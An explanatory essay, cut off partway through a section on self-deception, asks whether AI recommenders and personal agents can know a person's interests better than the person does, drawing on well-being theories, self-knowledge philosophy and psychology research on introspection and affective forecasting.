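# Whether an AI System Can Know a Person's Interests Better Than the Person Does

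## What a person's interests are, and what knowing them better would mean

Many AI systems now keep a model of each user. A video app, online shop or personal assistant infers what someone wants from their clicks, messages and purchases, and uses this to order a feed, give advice or spend money. Whether such a system could know a person's interests better than the person does depends partly on its accuracy, which psychologists and computer scientists can test. It also depends on what interests are, which philosophers have disagreed about since Plato. In the broadest sense, a person's interests are whatever makes their life go better for them, whether or not they currently want it.

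Suppose Ruth watches a feed of short videos on her phone from about eleven to one every night. When friends ask what she would like to change, she says she wants to read more. But she gets up at six and has been short of sleep for months, so sleeping during those two hours would do her the most good.

The app has plenty of evidence that Ruth wants videos, mainly of restaurant kitchens. This is a revealed preference, a want that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Her stated preference, the want she reports when asked, is for reading. Suppose she thinks it over on a free Saturday and finds that she is happy with half an hour of kitchen videos, which she and her sister send each other, and would be glad to lose the rest. She also finds that she still wants to read, but novels rather than the improving books she had been promising herself. These are her endorsed preferences,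 the wants a person still approves of after reflection. She doesn't think about sleep, but most people would still say that she is worse off without it, even if she never came to care about it.

### Four accounts of what is good for a person

Whether an AI system can know a person's interests better than the person does depends on what interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories in the usual way, into those based on pleasure, desire and objective goods. Desire theories differ over whether what counts is a person's actual desires or the desires they would have with better information.

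Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, measured an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is. If Bentham was right, a system that knew Ruth's interests would have to know how much she enjoys each video, how flat she feels by one o'clock, and what the next day is like on five hours' sleep. Viewing time is a poor measure of any of these. The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives without their knowing they were on it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as to have the experience of doing them. Many philosophers treat this objection as decisive, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not, and hedonists can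 reply that the intuition against the machine may be unreliable.

On a desire theory, what is good for people is getting what they want. A desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, however the person feels about it, so someone on Nozick's experience machine who wants to write a novel but only seems to be writing one has not got what they want. Much of the theory's standing comes from economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but choices can be observed, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal. A log of someone's behaviour comes closer to being a record of what is good for them on this account than on the others.

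Satisfying a desire does not always make a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning and severe suffering if the user goes without. If every satisfied desire made a life better, starting on the drug would be a good idea, since it guarantees one satisfied desire a day for life. The usual solution is to give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Ruth's two hours of viewing contain a hundred or more small wants, each satisfied within a minute or so. Together they outweigh her one wish to spend her evenings differently if all desires count equally, but not if wishes about her life as a whole come first. A system that used this theory would therefore need to know which of her desires govern the others, and a viewing log doesn't record that.

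People also want things that turn out badly for them. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, described someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie but has unknowingly developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie is surely not in this person's interests, even though they want it. Heathwood's answer is that "in my interests" has two senses. Eating the pie is good in itself for someone who wants it that much, but bad all things considered, because the sickness that follows frustrates many other desires. The same may be true of Ruth watching the next video. She wants to watch it, but tomorrow's tiredness will get in the way of other things she wants, so a desire theorist can agree that she should be asleep even if she has no particular desire to sleep. To reach that verdict, a system would have to work out how a late night would affect her other desires, most of which have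 nothing to do with video.

The more common response to the pie example is to change the theory, so that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. A system would then need to know what Ruth would want if she were fully informed, although she has made all her clicks without being fully informed.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. On this view, a system would need to know what belongs on the list and how Ruth is doing on each item. What belongs on the list is hardly a fact about Ruth, so a system could know it without any data about her. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that a thing can be good for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some defenders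 accept the charge and say that a theory can be élitist and true. Others propose a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge benefits only people who also enjoy it or want it. A list can also include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. In that case, a system that arranged Ruth's evenings perfectly would still deprive her of some autonomy.

All four accounts probably agree that Ruth should go to bed, so her case is easy. John Rawls imagined a harder case, in which a gifted person's chief aim in life is to count blades of grass. If this person is well informed and free of neurosis, some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for the grass-counter, but others find that absurd. More data about this person would not settle the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of well-being ultimately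 rests on reflective judgement, including those that also use empirical evidence. So a company building a system to serve its users' interests has to choose an account of interests, either explicitly or implicitly through its choice of data.

### Three readings of "knows better"

"The app knows Ruth better than she knows herself" can mean at least three things.

- On the predictive reading, the app forecasts her choices or reactions more accurately than she does.
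- On the explanatory reading, it has a more accurate account of why she chooses or reacts as she does.
- On the evaluative reading, it judges more accurately what is good for her.

The first can be true while the last is false. Suppose Ruth opens the app at eleven and tells herself she will stop at a quarter past, as she has on most nights for a year. The app's model, fitted to data from those nights, gives a high probability that she will still be watching at half past twelve, and she is. The app is better than Ruth at predicting what she will do.

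The viewing record fits several explanations of why Ruth is still watching. She may be enjoying herself, she may be putting off the morning because her job has become unpleasant, or it may be because her phone charges next to the bed. The app can forecast her viewing correctly without knowing which explanation is true. Ruth may not know either, so on the explanatory reading, neither clearly knows her interests better.

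If someone asked Ruth at half past twelve what would be good for her, she would say, without putting the phone down, that she ought to be asleep, and she would be right. The app's model estimates what she will watch. It predicts that better than she does, but it makes no judgement about what is good for her. Even if its selections were treated as such a judgement, they would imply that she needs to watch another video of a restaurant kitchen, and her own judgement would be better.

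Ruth's doctor has never looked at her feed and could not guess what she will watch next, but knows a good deal about what months of short sleep do to people. The doctor may therefore be a better judge than Ruth or the app of how her sleep affects her interests.

Prediction can still be relevant to interests, depending on what a system predicts. A forecast that Ruth will watch the next video is weak evidence about her good on any of the four accounts. An accurate forecast of how rested and cheerful she will be on Thursday would give a hedonist much of what they want to know, and it would be useful on the other accounts too.

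Judging Ruth's interests better than she does would not give a system the right to decide for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, since someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also believe that nobody may interfere with how they live. The doctor is in roughly this position, because knowing that Ruth should sleep entitles the doctor to tell her so but not to take away her phone.

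### What a profile is

Ruth's doctor and her sister each have an external model of her, which is a representation of her wants or interests held by someone or something else. An AI system's external model usually includes a profile, the stored record of what the system has inferred about one person.

A recommender system, the software that selects and orders items for a user, starts building a profile with a log. Each time the app shows Ruth a video, it records what the video was, when she saw it, how long she stayed and whether she liked it or sent it to anyone. From the log, a statistical model estimates things about her that nobody entered, such as that she prefers kitchen videos to travel videos and is less choosy after midnight. It fills gaps in her record with data from other users. If thousands of users with similar histories also watch videos about knife sharpening, the model predicts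 that Ruth will like them before she has seen one. The estimates are mostly numbers, and they may not correspond to anything Ruth would recognise as a description of herself. The app uses them to choose what to show next, then logs her response and adjusts the estimates slightly. It repeats this process many times an hour.

In *Homo Deus*, a talk on his book of the same name, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) said that Amazon can tell from a Kindle which pages a reader takes slowly, which quickly, and where the reader gives up. With a camera and face-recognition software, it could also tell when the reader laughs or is bored. With sensors on or in the body, which Harari thought possible within five to ten years, it could follow the reader's blood pressure from sentence to sentence. Each step moves the profile from what people choose towards what they feel. A hedonist would count that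 as real progress towards knowing their interests, but it would not settle whether reading *War and Peace* was worth a month of the reader's time.

### The claim that algorithms will know us better

That talk also contains the best-known version of the popular claim that a large technology company with enough data about a person, and the computing power to process it, could build software that "knows you better than you know yourself". Harari presented this as the central idea of "dataism", a worldview that places authority in data, where earlier ages had placed it in God and then in human feelings. He also said that the talk described possibilities, not forecasts. He argued that an algorithm need not be perfect for people to let it decide what they study or whom they marry. It only has to do better than the average human, and people make terrible mistakes in these decisions.

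Harari cited Google Maps as evidence that people had begun handing decisions over to algorithms. A driver's instinct is to turn right, the app says to turn left, and after a few traffic jams the driver learns to obey the app. But the driver chose the destination and knows within the hour whether the advice was good. Someone deciding whether to marry is in large part still working out what they want. They may not know for ten years whether the advice was good, and the answer may then depend on who is looking back. The Maps example shows that people will trust a system about means once it has proved itself, but it is much weaker evidence that they will trust one about ends.

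A stronger example comes from Harari's own life. *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that Harari told an audience at Stanford in 2019 that he had not realised he was gay until he was 21. He suggested that an AI system could have worked it out sooner. A system that had inferred this would have known something true and important about what he wanted that he did not know himself, which goes beyond forecasting clicks. That leaves open what it would have been good for him to do about it, and whether a machine should have been the one to tell him. Harari himself worried that the algorithm might tell someone else, such as an advertiser or an authoritarian government.

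### Agents that act on the profile

For most of the time since that talk, a wrong profile usually led to a bad recommendation. In the autumn of 2026, two large companies released personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through the user's own accounts. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and that once given a goal it keeps working without further prompting. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever services the user connects. Dots at first required a $100-a-month subscription. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 and extended them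 to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August about an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask". The examples are more modest than these promises. In one, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Judging that this serves the user's interests doesn't require a theory of well-being, because most people would like the $300.

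Other chores look simple but require a judgment about the person's interests. One user credited Muse with finding and cancelling forgotten subscriptions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Suppose Ruth pays for an e-book service and has not opened it in four months. Judged by her revealed preference, the service is a waste of money and the agent should cancel it. But her stated preference makes it the one subscription to keep, and the agent might do better to remind her of it at ten in the evening. An agent that acts before she asks has to choose which preference to follow.

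Whom the knowledge serves also matters. At the launch, Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). The promise directly addresses Harari's worry about advertisers, but it did not satisfy the cybersecurity consultant Tate Jarrow, whom ABC News quoted as unwilling to trust Meta with so much access to personal information. His doubt concerns Meta's record with user data, so it would remain however well Muse understood its users.

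For now, the user still decides whether to make a purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes OpenAI's payment feature, launched in November, which has the user review the items and the total, choose a card and approve the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. While that step remains, an agent that misunderstands Ruth causes her little more trouble than having to refuse. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would make it more important that the agent understands them correctly.

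## Reasons to think people know their own interests best

OpenAI makes its agent ask the user for approval before each purchase. One reason to do so is that the user may be the better judge of what to buy. Three arguments support the general view that people are the best judges of their own interests. They appeal to people's access to their own minds, their knowledge of their own circumstances, and their authority to decide some of what they want. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and each is stronger for some choices than for others.

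Here are three such choices. Ruth, out for dinner, is deciding between lemon sorbet and apple pie. She is also wondering whether to leave her job, which has become unpleasant, and train as a teacher. Her friend Tom has decided to stop drinking.

### Access to one's own mind

The argument from access has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ruth is directly aware of her own sensations, wants and intentions, and nobody else is.
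2. What is good for Ruth depends mainly on these.
3. So Ruth is better placed than anyone else to know what is good for her.

Philosophers call the advantage in the first premise privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides it into the claim that self-knowledge is especially secure and the claim that people get some of it by a method they can use only on themselves, traditionally introspection. Neither claim implies that people are infallible about themselves, and few philosophers now think they are. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate actually does trust her mother, so she has acquired a false belief about her own attitude and overlooked the real one. An AI system that confidently told Ruth what she felt could mislead her in the same way.

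Privileged access is most convincing for sensations. Many philosophers hold that there is no gap between how a pain seems and how it is, which leaves little room for error. Outside measurements also depend on introspection. A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have matched scans to what people said they were feeling. Likewise, the body sensors that Harari imagined could detect enjoyment from a jump in blood pressure only if enough readers had reported enjoying themselves when it happened.

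Looking inward does not obviously reveal a person's lasting wants and values, because these consist partly in being ready to act and feel in certain ways. Someone who wants lemonade, for example, is ready to go to the fridge if they think there is some in it, and to feel pleased at the prospect. Several philosophers conclude that people have to work out their lasting wants from evidence. One of them, Krista Lawlor, describes a woman named Katherine who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head. The words could express a real longing or an idle daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child.

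If Katherine finds out by inference, the access argument is weaker, because someone with more evidence might infer more accurately. Gilbert Ryle thought that people's knowledge of themselves differs from an outside observer's at most in degree, because they are always there to watch themselves. Ruth's phone is also with her for much of the day, and it keeps better records. Psychologists have also found that people often misidentify what influenced their own choices.

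A defender of access can reply that Katherine has evidence nobody else has, since only she heard the words and felt the happiness. This advantage is real but smaller than the first premise implies, because a large amount of ordinary evidence can outweigh a little private evidence. Sydney Shoemaker made a bolder reply, arguing that a rational creature could not be blind to its own beliefs and desires, because part of having them is believing that one has them. Critics doubt that real people are rational enough for this argument to apply.

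So the case for privileged access is strong for present sensations and much weaker for lasting values. Privileged access also doesn't extend to the future. *The nature and reach of privileged access* (2008) describes it as a thesis about a person's own present mental states, which don't include how Ruth will feel on Thursday. The second premise also has problems, because someone with perfect access to their craving for cherry pie could still not know they are allergic to cherries.

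This argument is strongest for the choice of dessert. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that people have authority, within a margin of error, over what tastes better to them right now. The argument is weaker for Ruth's possible change of career. She can tell that she dreads Monday mornings, but she has to infer whether she values security more than interesting work, much as her sister would. Tom knows very well that he craves a drink at six o'clock, but the craving misleads him about what is good for him.

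### Knowledge of one's own circumstances

John Stuart Mill's argument from circumstance, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that a person's good depends on many particular facts about their life, and that the person knows most of these facts and outsiders don't. The argument doesn't require introspection to be special. Mill wrote that even ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and situation. Outsiders who want to overrule Ruth must therefore rely on "general presumptions" about what is good for people. These may be false, and even if they are true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them to her. Mill added that people have far more at stake in their own lives than outsiders do.

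The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why such facts tend not to reach outsiders. Arguing against central planning, he granted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the knowledge a shipper uses to make a living filling half-empty steamers. Statistics leave this knowledge out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, but that he also needs information from elsewhere, which in a market reaches him mostly through prices. By the same reasoning, an app would do better to tell Ruth what she doesn't know than to decide for her.

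A planner in 1945 worked from averages, but companies now have profiles of individual people. The video app times Ruth's viewing to the second. An agent with access to her email and calendar would have details of her performance review and her mother's hospital appointments. If phones now send companies the details that Hayek thought could not reach a central office, the second premise may no longer hold. Researchers have used film ratings from the website MovieLens to test how much people still know that isn't in their records.

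The best reply is that a system still has to interpret the details. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) discusses a tool that bioethicists have proposed for predicting what patients who cannot decide for themselves would want, partly from their emails and social media posts. He asks whether it could tell someone how much they would value being a parent. The tool might find that the person watches a lot of baby videos. To predict from this how much they would value parenthood, it needs a rule, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. That rule comes from other people, so the system still relies on the kind of general presumptions Mill described.

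Villiger accepts that a rule can also come from the person's own past choices. Someone who has always chosen vanilla over strawberry will probably do so again. This works for frequent choices between similar things. It is fairly easy to predict which of two films someone will prefer, but harder to predict whether they would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom, because there are fewer records of people choosing between such different things.

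The argument from circumstance is therefore weak for desserts. A restaurant app with five years of Ruth's orders has most of the relevant information, although it may not have a record of the lemon tart she ate at lunch. The argument is much stronger for her career. She has never changed careers, so she has left no record of similar choices. She knows that she is patient with her sister's children and short with her colleagues, and that she could not work for the head of the nearest school. Teachers' pay and the trainee dropout rate belong to the expert knowledge that Hayek conceded, and an AI system could tell her more about those than she is likely to find out alone.

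Mill imagined a critic asking why society should not protect adults from drunkenness and gambling, which people have "tried and condemned from the beginning of the world". The critic seems to be right about what can be known, since Tom's doctor needs few details of his life to know that he should drink less. Mill replied partly that society has a person's whole childhood in which to teach prudence. But he said his strongest argument was that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly, because people consult their own preferences and ignore the good of the person concerned. This argument concerns the motives of those who interfere, so it would still have force if they knew everything about Tom. It applies to an AI system to the extent that the company behind it has something to gain from what he does. Tom's own knowledge is most useful for working out how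 to stop, because he knows which friends he can tell and which evenings will be difficult.

### Wants that a person settles by deciding

The argument from authorship makes a stranger claim:

1. Some questions about what a person wants have no answer until the person decides.
2. Nobody can know the answer to a question that doesn't yet have one.
3. So on these questions an external model has no fact to know until the person decides.

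If this is right, Ruth's advantage over the app does not come from observing herself more closely. On these questions she isn't observing anything.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran connects self-knowledge with the difference between the first-person and third-person perspectives on oneself. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about governments and armies and makes up her mind, rather than searching her memory for a belief. Moran argues that she is entitled to answer this way because nobody could think rationally without assuming that their attitudes follow their reasons. Intentions are an even clearer case. If Ruth decides to train as a teacher, she intends to, and she knows it without evidence about herself.

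Critics object that thinking about the question may produce a new belief, and so fail to reveal what Ruth believed before. This is a problem for explaining how people discover their existing attitudes. The authorship argument, however, relies on something close to this claim as a premise. The claim still raises the problem of whether Ruth is the one who produces the new attitude.

Experiments on preferences make this problem worse. In 1971 studies by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people compared pairs of bets. One bet was almost certain to pay a small amount, such as $4. The other had about a one-in-three chance of paying more, such as $16. Many people chose the safer bet but then set a higher selling price for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention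 to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the payoff. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

This supports the claim that there may be no settled want for a profile to record. But it is a problem for the view that people author their own wants, because authorship requires more than responding to a prompt. The gamblers did not decide to prefer one bet when choosing and the other when pricing. Their answers depended largely on the form of the question, so a company that designs the questions could influence the answers.

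Tom's decision to stop drinking involves more than predicting whether he will. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who resolves to stop but, knowing his own history, expects to gamble again. Suppose that Tom has given up drinking four times before, and an app that uses this history estimates an 80% chance that he will be drinking by Friday. The forecast may be sound. But if Tom treats it as the answer to whether he intends to stop, he has abandoned his resolution, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he only learned something about it.

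Heal and Reginster, two of the critics Moran answers in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, ask what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself. Tom can take that view without going wrong if he uses the forecast to keep his resolution, for example by staying away from the pub on Friday. In any case, authorship covers only what he intends. Stopping was good for him before he decided to do it, and his doctor could have known that.

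### Hard choices and AI advice

Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further and argues that a decision can sometimes change which option a person has most reason to choose. In what she calls a hard choice, each option is better in some respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Suppose Ruth tastes both desserts and judges that neither is better. The waiter then adds whipped cream to the pie. Ruth likes it more than the plain pie but still doesn't judge it better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been exactly equal, this small improvement would have made the pie better than the sorbet, so they were not equal, although neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are close enough in value that neither is better, but too different in kind to be equal.

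Chang thinks many career choices are like this. Neither the facts nor Ruth's existing wants settle whether she should teach. Ruth can then commit herself to something about one option, such as the security of her present job, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. Or she can drift, taking the easiest course or the one that would please her parents. Chang considers both responses rational. Until Ruth commits, neither career is better for her, so no profile could show that one is.

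The simplest alternative is that one career is better and Ruth doesn't know which, though a better-informed system might. Chang replies that Ruth has tasted both desserts and has nothing left to find out about them, yet neither is better. She concludes that a choice can be hard without ignorance, and she extends this to careers. This extension is the weakest step in her argument, because Ruth can find out what a sorbet is like in two mouthfuls but may not be able to find out what teaching is like until she has done it. Chang answers that people need only enough confidence to act on, given the stakes, and that they can sometimes be this confident that neither option is better. She admits that such confidence is harder to reach when the stakes are high. So authorship probably covers some career choices, but it is difficult to tell which ones. It never covers a choice between a good job and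 a plainly worse one, because on her view commitment creates reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, applies this to AI. She imagines a careers app that tells users what percentage of people like them have succeeded in law and in graphic design. Used this way, the app is an aid and the user still decides. She expects systems that make the choice themselves to spread anyway, and wants designers to make them recognise hard choices. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares relying on current systems to obeying well-meaning parents who want their child to be a doctor. Medicine may be a good career, but a child who always obeys becomes the person the parents wanted. She wants the system to present hard choices to the user instead. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, also sees a design problem, arguing that agents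 which optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options with no common measure.

Behavioural data won't easily show an AI system which choices were hard for a person. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If they commit to tennis, they will choose it again next time, as if they had always preferred it. If they drift, they may play tennis one week and football the next, as if they were indifferent. He suggests that programmers look for other signs, such as options that serve different kinds of value, or a record that fits several explanations equally well.

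Ruth could also talk the decision over with a chatbot, which might mention that teaching would make her someone who takes responsibility for other people's children. If she recognises that as a reason and adopts it, Villiger counts the commitment as her own, even though the chatbot produced the words. He does not count it as her own if she simply asks which job to take and does as the chatbot says. She is then using the chatbot as a coin toss, which Chang thinks is the wrong way to settle a hard choice.

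## Self-deception and other failures of self-knowledge

Suppose Ruth says that she wants to teach because she loves explaining things, that she would be happier in a school, and that she is good with words. She could be wrong about all three. She may want to teach for some other reason, she may misjudge how she will feel in a school, and other people may judge her ability more accurately than she does. She may also be deceiving herself, which means holding a false belief about herself because she is motivated to hold it. Psychologists study these four failures in different ways, and an outside observer is better placed to correct some of them than others.

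### Not knowing why one acted

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented to participants as a consumer survey, in which interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

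Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices but report whatever cause seems plausible. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had added to the emotional impact, but the students who read the scene without it were just as moved. When the students who hadn't read the description saw it afterwards, they predicted almost the same effect that the others had reported. Both groups apparently relied on the same theory about what moves readers.

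This doesn't show that outsiders do better. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, yet their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than people's reports. They discovered the position effect by accident, while testing whether the smell of the clothes mattered. They could see it only by comparing dozens of shoppers, and the comparison can't identify which shoppers chose by position. An online shop could run the same comparison on millions of customers by shuffling the order of its goods. It could then explain its sales in a way no customer could, but it still wouldn't know why Ruth bought a particular pair.

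People do much better at reporting the considerations they were deliberately weighing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that a statistical model inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes. Participants' reports were also more accurate than the estimates of strangers who saw all their choices and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

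The conditions favoured participants, because the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The researchers treated the fitted model as the truth, so participants could match it but never beat it. Still, the strangers had much the same evidence as a shop with a purchase log, and they did worse than the people who had made the choices.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) suggests how both sets of findings could be right. It argues that the stockings study asked people about the psychological causes of their decision, whereas introspection is properly about the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might know that she was comparing the stockings for quality without knowing that their order had biased the comparison.

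A Swedish experiment seemed more damaging, because people in it explained choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People spotted 13% of the 354 swaps at the time and no more than 26% by any measure. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

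Other experiments have reproduced the effect, but with very different detection rates. People detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 41% in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, and 61% in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, where the task was to identify a person.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice when their choice has been swapped but keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures,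 even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Grassi and colleagues used no card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each picture, so Johansson's participants may have noticed less. But Grassi's results show that a person's silence is weak evidence of ignorance, because the eye-tracker detected something people knew but had not said.

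### Mispredicting one's own feelings

Ruth's belief that she would be happier as a teacher is an affective forecast, a prediction of her own future feelings. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes an "impact bias", in which people often overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. One cause is that they picture the event without everything else that will be going on. When Ruth imagines teaching, she pictures a classroom but not the bus or her mother's hospital appointments. People also underestimate how quickly they will make sense of a setback and recover from it.

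Researchers disagree about how large the bias is. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues argue that much of the bias comes from how questionnaires work, and that people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event itself. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts.

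People forecast their feelings on ordinary days fairly well. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people in Australia forecast the next day's feelings every evening for a week, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants also reported their feelings several times a day. They overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points. Their forecasts distinguished good days from bad ones but exaggerated the difference. When someone forecast a day ten points better than their usual, it turned out about three points better than usual on average.

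How accurately people forecast their negative feelings depends on which ratings the forecasts are compared with. The forecasts averaged 30, the same as people's ratings when they looked back on the day that evening, but the ratings they gave during the day averaged 24. A hedonist would presumably go by the ratings made during the day, and conclude that people both expect and remember more unhappiness than they feel.

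People can sometimes predict their own reactions more accurately by asking someone who has already had the experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had 25 women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time magazine, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how highly another woman had rated a date with him. Those who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. The result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation. Participants wrongly expected information about the event to be more useful. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60 percent.

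Both samples were small. In later work for the US National Science Foundation, researchers at Harvard found that Koreans also underused other people's reports. The researchers also found that reports from strangers were as useful as reports from friends, although people expected friends' reports to be better.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself. That is plausible for a speed date, but people probably differ more in how much they enjoy a career in teaching, so Ruth would do well to ask several teachers, including one or two who left.

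A recommender system that fills gaps in Ruth's profile with other users' data relies on a similar idea, but its data are usually worse for the purpose. The women in Gilbert's experiment knew by introspection how much they had enjoyed the date, and they reported it. A viewing log shows only that other users kept watching. The experiment therefore supports using one person's knowledge of a present or recent feeling to correct another person's forecast, but it doesn't establish whether a machine can forecast better than the person can.

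### Traits that other people see better

In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which separates traits that people judge better in themselves from traits that others judge better in them. She compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers. People were better at judging their own traits when these were hard to see from outside, such as proneness to anxiety, while others were better at judging traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence. Both could judge visible and fairly neutral traits, such as how outgoing someone is.

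Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested the model on six abilities in 448 Austrian pupils. Each pupil took a test of each ability. The pupil and two randomly chosen classmates also estimated the pupil's abilities. The table gives the correlations between these estimates and the test scores.

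| Ability | Own estimate, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Own estimate, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Numerical | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

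Classmates had a clear advantage only for verbal ability, and only at 14. Most of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected others to judge creativity better, as in Vazire's study, but pupils judged their own creativity at least as well as their classmates did. The pupils had some help because they estimated each ability right after taking the test for it, but their estimates were still not very accurate. Neubauer and Hofer (2022) report in *Believing in one's abilities* that self-estimates across many fields correlate with measured performance at only about 0.3. In their later studies, others often judged people's verbal intelligence better than people judged their own, and friends and partners were often more accurate than acquaintances.

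So Ruth's sister may well be a better judge of Ruth's skill with words, while Ruth probably knows more about how she copes with a bad day. An AI system with years of Ruth's emails might judge her skill with words better than either of them, because it would have samples of her writing to assess. That assessment would help her decide whether she could teach, but not whether she should.

### Two theories of self-deception

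Ruth's misjudgement of her verbal ability could be an honest mistake. Self-deception also requires a motive, which makes it puzzling. Someone who deceives another person knows the truth and intends to hide it. If Tom, before he decided to stop drinking, deceived himself about how much he drank, it seems he must have both known and not known the truth at once.
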